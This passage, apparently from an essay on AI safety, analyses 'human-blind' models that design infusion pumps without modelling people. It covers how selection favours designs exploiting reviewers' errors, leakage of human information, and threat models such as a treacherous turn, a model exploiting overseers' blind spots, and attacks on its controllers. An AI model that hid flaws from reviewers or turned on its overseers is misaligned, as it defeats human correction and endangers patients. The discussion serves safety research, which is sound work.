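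They called the check they wanted an *independent audit*, meaning that people judge a design that was not shaped to win their approval. A calculation shows how much this independence matters. Suppose the reviewers' score for a design is its true quality plus their error, and that quality and error are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. If a system searches a million random designs for the one with the highest predicted score, the winner will score about 6.9 above average. On average, about 3.4 of this is quality and 3.4 is error.

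A human-blind model looks for the design that best satisfies the brief. Suppose the brief is as imperfect as the reviewers, but its errors are unrelated to theirs. The best of a million designs will again have a true quality of about 3.4, but now the reviewers will also score it about 3.4 on average, because the search did not favour their mistakes. In this example, human-blindness lets the reviewers find out how good the design is and reject it if the brief left out something important, but it does not improve the design itself.

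The division of labour can easily break the assumption that the errors are unrelated. An ergonomist who overlooks nurses' gloves when she writes the brief will probably overlook them again when she reviews the design. Projects should therefore have different specialists write the brief and review the designs, and should test the result on nurses who took part in neither.

### Picking the best-looking of 100 designs

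Even a model with no information about reviewers can produce a misleading design if the reviewers have enough designs to choose from. Suppose they score 100 designs and pick the one with the highest score. The highest of 100 random draws from a normal distribution is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The scores here have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4, so the winner scores about 3.5 above average. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of this:

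| Designs to choose from | Winner's score | True quality | Reviewers' error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Choosing from 100 designs is still worthwhile, since the winner is 1.8 standard deviations better than a design picked at random. But the reviewers will think it is about twice as far above average as it is. If new reviewers with independent errors scored the same design, their average would be close to 1.8. Specialists who find different problems (the evaluator effect) have errors that are at least partly independent, so averaging their scores helps. If four independent reviewers averaged their scores, the highest-scoring of 100 designs would be about 2.2 standard deviations above average, and its score would overstate its quality by only about 0.6.

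Kumar and Garrabrant recognised a similar problem. When developers notice a flawed plan, they reject it, debug the system and try again. Over many attempts, this favours systems whose flaws the developers don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant called this *outer-loop optimisation* and argued that it is weaker than the pressure on a system that models approval, because such a system optimises internally and much more often.

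The calculation supports them only up to a point. A million attempts produce less than twice as much error as a hundred, so a modest amount of human selection already causes much of the error. But real training can move steadily towards whatever earns approval, so it could go much further than a million random draws. Their reply is probably right for a system trained on human ratings, but reviewers who look at hundreds of candidates still need a separate test of the one they choose.

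### When the developers make a mistake

Kumar and Garrabrant also argued that human models make bugs more dangerous. The first powerful AI system will probably differ somewhat from what its developers intended, and a bug can change how its knowledge affects its behaviour. The very worst outcomes depend on detailed information about what people want, so they become more likely if the system has that information. Kumar and Garrabrant gave the toy example of a bug that reverses the sign of the system's objective. A system meant to satisfy human preferences would then act against them, while a system meant to solve puzzles would fail at them, which is mostly harmless.

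A psychological model of the overseers would also help a faulty system predict which mistakes they are likely to make and which loopholes they will miss. If the system accurately represents what people value and acts to protect it, an outsider could control the system by threatening those things. Kumar and Garrabrant added that sufficiently detailed models of people might themselves be capable of suffering.

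These arguments concern systems far more powerful than pump design requires. They are less reassuring about ordinary engineering, since a reversed sign in a pump's dose calculation can kill a patient regardless of what the model learned in training. The brief also restores some of the dangerous information, such as a drug's maximum safe concentration. A model that pursued the opposite of the brief could use that figure, though it would still have no information about how to persuade a nurse to ignore the result.

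### How much the specialists reveal

Every round gives the model some information about people, and the *Deep Ignorance* experiments showed that models can use facts from a prompt even when developers have filtered them out of the training data. The simplest message, a choice among eight designs, is equivalent to answering three yes-or-no questions, so it conveys at most 3 bits, and 20 rounds convey at most 60. A page of English prose has about 2,500 characters and contains very roughly one bit of information per character, so a single page of written feedback can convey about 2,500 bits.

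| What the specialists pass on | Approximate information | Main subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 choices, each from eight designs | Up to 60 bits | The reviewers' judgement |
| 20 pages of comments | 50,000 bits | The designs, the reviewers and the users |
| A 100-page brief | 250,000 bits | The device, with some facts about users |

Bits are only a rough guide to the danger because they measure how much information there is, not what it is about. Most of a pump brief concerns motors, batteries and fluids, whereas all 60 bits in the choices concern reviewers' preferences. Sixty bits are also enough to single out one possibility from about a billion billion. But a message is useful only to a system that can interpret it. A system that models people could do a lot with a message as short as "Reviewers never read the appendix", while a human-blind model might do nothing with it.

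No one can calculate how much information about people a large model contains. Garrabrant suggested that inspectors might look for something like the information a system shares with humans, but he said the standard measure of shared information is intractable to compute and the right concept may not exist yet.

#### Feedback on reasoning

How much the AI learns about people also depends on whether specialists judge the finished design or the reasoning behind it. They can check a design against measurements such as flow rate or battery life, which don't depend much on who does the checking. Comments on reasoning reveal what the reviewer finds convincing, suspicious or easy to follow. During the conversation, Shah came to accept that such feedback necessarily teaches a system about people, because there is no neat way to define good reasoning independently of humans.

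He guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the information about people by ten in a physics task but add only about 1% in a sales or marketing task, which already contains so much of it. By the same logic, comments on how the model designed a pump's motor would add proportionally more of this information than comments on how it designed the alarms.

#### Purposes that show through the task

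The requirements reveal something about the people who wrote them. Kumar and Garrabrant pointed out that even abstract puzzles contain information about their designers. A pump brief might ask for a two-second press to turn off the power, settings that are kept after a shutdown, and alarms in the range of human hearing. A capable model could infer that something outside the pump presses the wrong key, needs its earlier settings back, and responds to sound.

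Specialists can remove the word "nurse" from a brief, but they can't remove the reason for each requirement without removing the requirement. They can add irrelevant requirements to disguise the pattern, but the model would then waste effort on them and might make the pump worse.

### Inferring withheld facts from scattered hints

A model can also combine hints from separate documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 further on the distances between known cities and five places identified only by numbers, such as "City 50337". No document named the five places, and each was at least 2,000 kilometres from the known cities used to locate it. The model could then often identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food. In other experiments, models trained on individual coin flips could classify a coin as biased or fair, and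 models trained on a function's inputs and outputs could write its definition.

A model trained on thousands of road standards could similarly combine the 2.5-second reaction time, the driver's eye height and the comfort limit on curves. It might infer that vehicles contain a slow controller that sees from about 3.5 feet above the road and dislikes sideways force. This would be a small model of a human that no single document contained.

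There are reasons to think the inference would stop well short of psychology. GPT-3.5 already had plenty of information about Paris and only had to connect it to a number, whereas a human-blind model has no comparable store of facts about people. The experiments also gave unreliable results, particularly when smaller models had to learn complex structures. Drexler noted that some facts can't be inferred from unrelated evidence, as the vocabulary of Chinese can't be inferred from physics. But he also warned that the limits of inference may be extraordinarily hard to judge when the evidence is informal knowledge about the world, and briefs contain some knowledge of that kind.

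Training the model on the hints had a much stronger effect than putting them in the prompt. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 examples in the prompt and did not let the model reason step by step, it did worse on every task than it had after training, and it essentially failed to identify the cities. The comparison is not quite even, because the model had seen about 5,000 examples for each place in training. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 with examples in the prompt. Models that write out long chains of reasoning can probably combine more hints, but developers could read that reasoning.

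Other experiments suggest that narrow training can have wide effects. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), models trained to make consistently risky choices could sometimes describe themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes models that were trained on examples confirming reliable sources and contradicting unreliable ones, and then absorbed more from the reliable sources. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to give 19th-century bird names, and it began to behave in general as if it came from that century.

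All these models had first learned from ordinary human text, so the narrow training could draw on extensive existing knowledge. The main danger for a human-blind model is therefore incomplete filtering. If some knowledge of people remains, a few thousand reviews from one hospital could connect that knowledge to the actual reviewers.

### Reducing the leaks

Drexler proposed *fixed technical formats*, in which a system receives tasks and returns results only as mathematical expressions, engineering specifications or similar representations. A pump form might have fields for flow rate, noise, weight and key spacing, but none for remarks about the night shift. The format would also limit the model's output. The imaginary transit system argued for its plans, but a model that can return only drawings and measurements has much less opportunity to persuade anyone.

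The drawback of a form is that specialists will leave out or distort any requirement that doesn't fit a field. Reviewers also lose the explanations they may need to tell whether an unusual feature is clever or a mistake. Adding a field for every exception solves this, but gradually turns the form back into free text.

A second measure is to restart the model from the same saved state for every task. What it learned from one project then does not carry over to the next, and according to Drexler, the consistent behaviour also makes debugging easier. Developers could also restart it for every round, supplying only the current brief and the design file. The model would then have no record of which candidates the reviewers had rejected.

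Restarting the model erases useful lessons along with information about people. It will suggest the same faulty valve on the next pump unless someone has written a rule against it. Drexler's catalogue of past designs would preserve some technical lessons, but it could also become a record of the reviewers' taste. If reviewers picked each of 1,000 entries from eight candidates, their choices would convey up to 3,000 bits, as much as they would over 50 projects of 20 rounds each. Drexler's version selects designs for novelty and performance, which reveals less about the reviewers but may preserve designs that nurses hated.

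The most valuable measure is probably to keep reviewers' comments out of training. This prevents the model from learning to produce designs that win their approval, so their check remains more independent. As a result, the model will keep making mistakes that the specialists consider obvious, and they will have to add each correction to the brief. Developers could still undermine the reviewers' independence by training several versions and keeping the one whose designs reviewers approve most often.

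All three measures do little harm to the design of a motor or battery, because the specialists can state most of what matters in a few numbers. The measures do much more harm to alarms and other coupled parts, where quick rounds and detailed comments help most. A project could apply the measures strictly to the whole pump and accept worse alarms, or have the specialists design the alarms themselves.

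### What human oversight would have added

Shah mainly objected that a developer who avoids human models also gives up human oversight of the system's reasoning. If people correct a system's reasoning as well as its output, they may be able to steer it away from dangerous goals and methods. But the system will learn about people from the corrections. A developer who judges only the results keeps more of this information from the system but has less control over how the system reaches them.

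Garrabrant accepted that this is a real drawback. A system that doesn't learn to reason from people has to discover how to reason by some other process, which he compared to evolution, and the result could be strange and difficult to understand. He argued that this risk differs in kind from the risk of manipulation, and he could not say confidently which was worse. Neither approach satisfied him, so he wanted researchers to work on both, though few were working on systems without human models.

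They also discussed how the comparison changes as systems become more capable. Shah mostly accepted that a somewhat superhuman system without a human model could not carry out a *treacherous turn*, in which a system behaves well until it can safely act against its overseers. He worried much more about a vastly more intelligent one. If it had goals of its own, it might want more resources, study the outside world to get them and learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant replied that he did not want to rely on such systems forever. Overall, Shah still thought, speaking loosely, that the approach based on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

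Specialists who judge finished designs don't provide the oversight that Shah wanted. They could recover part of it by inspecting the model's reasoning without training it on what they find. If they see something alarming, they can discard the model and start again. This passes little information to the next model beyond the fact that they rejected the last one. However, repeated rejection is another form of outer-loop selection that would eventually favour models whose reasoning merely looks harmless.

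### Safe parts in a risky whole

An AI that does not model people is only one part of the system that designs the pump. Drexler pointed out that engineering teams and markets achieve very broad abilities by combining narrow specialists, and that combinations of AI systems could do the same. He therefore warned that safe components can form an unsafe system.

This mistake is easy to make when the work is divided. Suppose the specialists are overworked, and their managers have an unrestricted model predict which designs they will approve. The human-blind model generates a million designs, the unrestricted model scores them, and the specialists see only the one with the highest score. Although the first model still has no model of people and the second does no engineering, together they search for whatever the specialists are most likely to approve. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation,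 about half of the winning design's score again comes from the reviewers' error. Drexler's translator could have a similar effect if it learned to present designs in whatever way users accepted most readily.

A model could also produce a dangerous combination by itself. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger warned that a model that reasons only about science and engineering could still build other models that reason about people. For example, if asked for better control software, it might design a learning system that learns to model its users.

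Developers therefore have to examine how the parts exchange information as well as what each part contains. This is hard because there is no clear boundary between solving a technical problem and making a strategic plan. Drexler placed the two on a continuum from circuit design to strategic planning.

### Harms that don't depend on knowledge of people

Even if every measure worked, a human-blind model could still cause serious harm, most simply by designing a bad product. A pump with a weak seal or a software fault can injure a patient without anyone being deceived, and a model that doesn't recognise an absurd dose is more likely to make some of these mistakes.

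A user could also misuse a model that is very good at chemistry or mechanical engineering to design a weapon, supplying any knowledge of the victims that the design requires. Withholding facts about the human body from the model would make this harder in some cases, but designing explosives and many toxic chemicals requires little knowledge of physiology.

Some attacks by the model itself would not require psychology either. A system that understands software might find a flaw in the computer that runs it. A participant in the discussion after Garrabrant and Shah's conversation said that a system able to reason about agents in general might attack its controllers without information that they are human. Hubinger thought that, in the limit, the most capable models trained on scientific problems would probably develop goals that conflict with people's interests. He hoped the lack of human modelling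 would make this easier to prevent in practice, but did not think confining a model to science would be enough.
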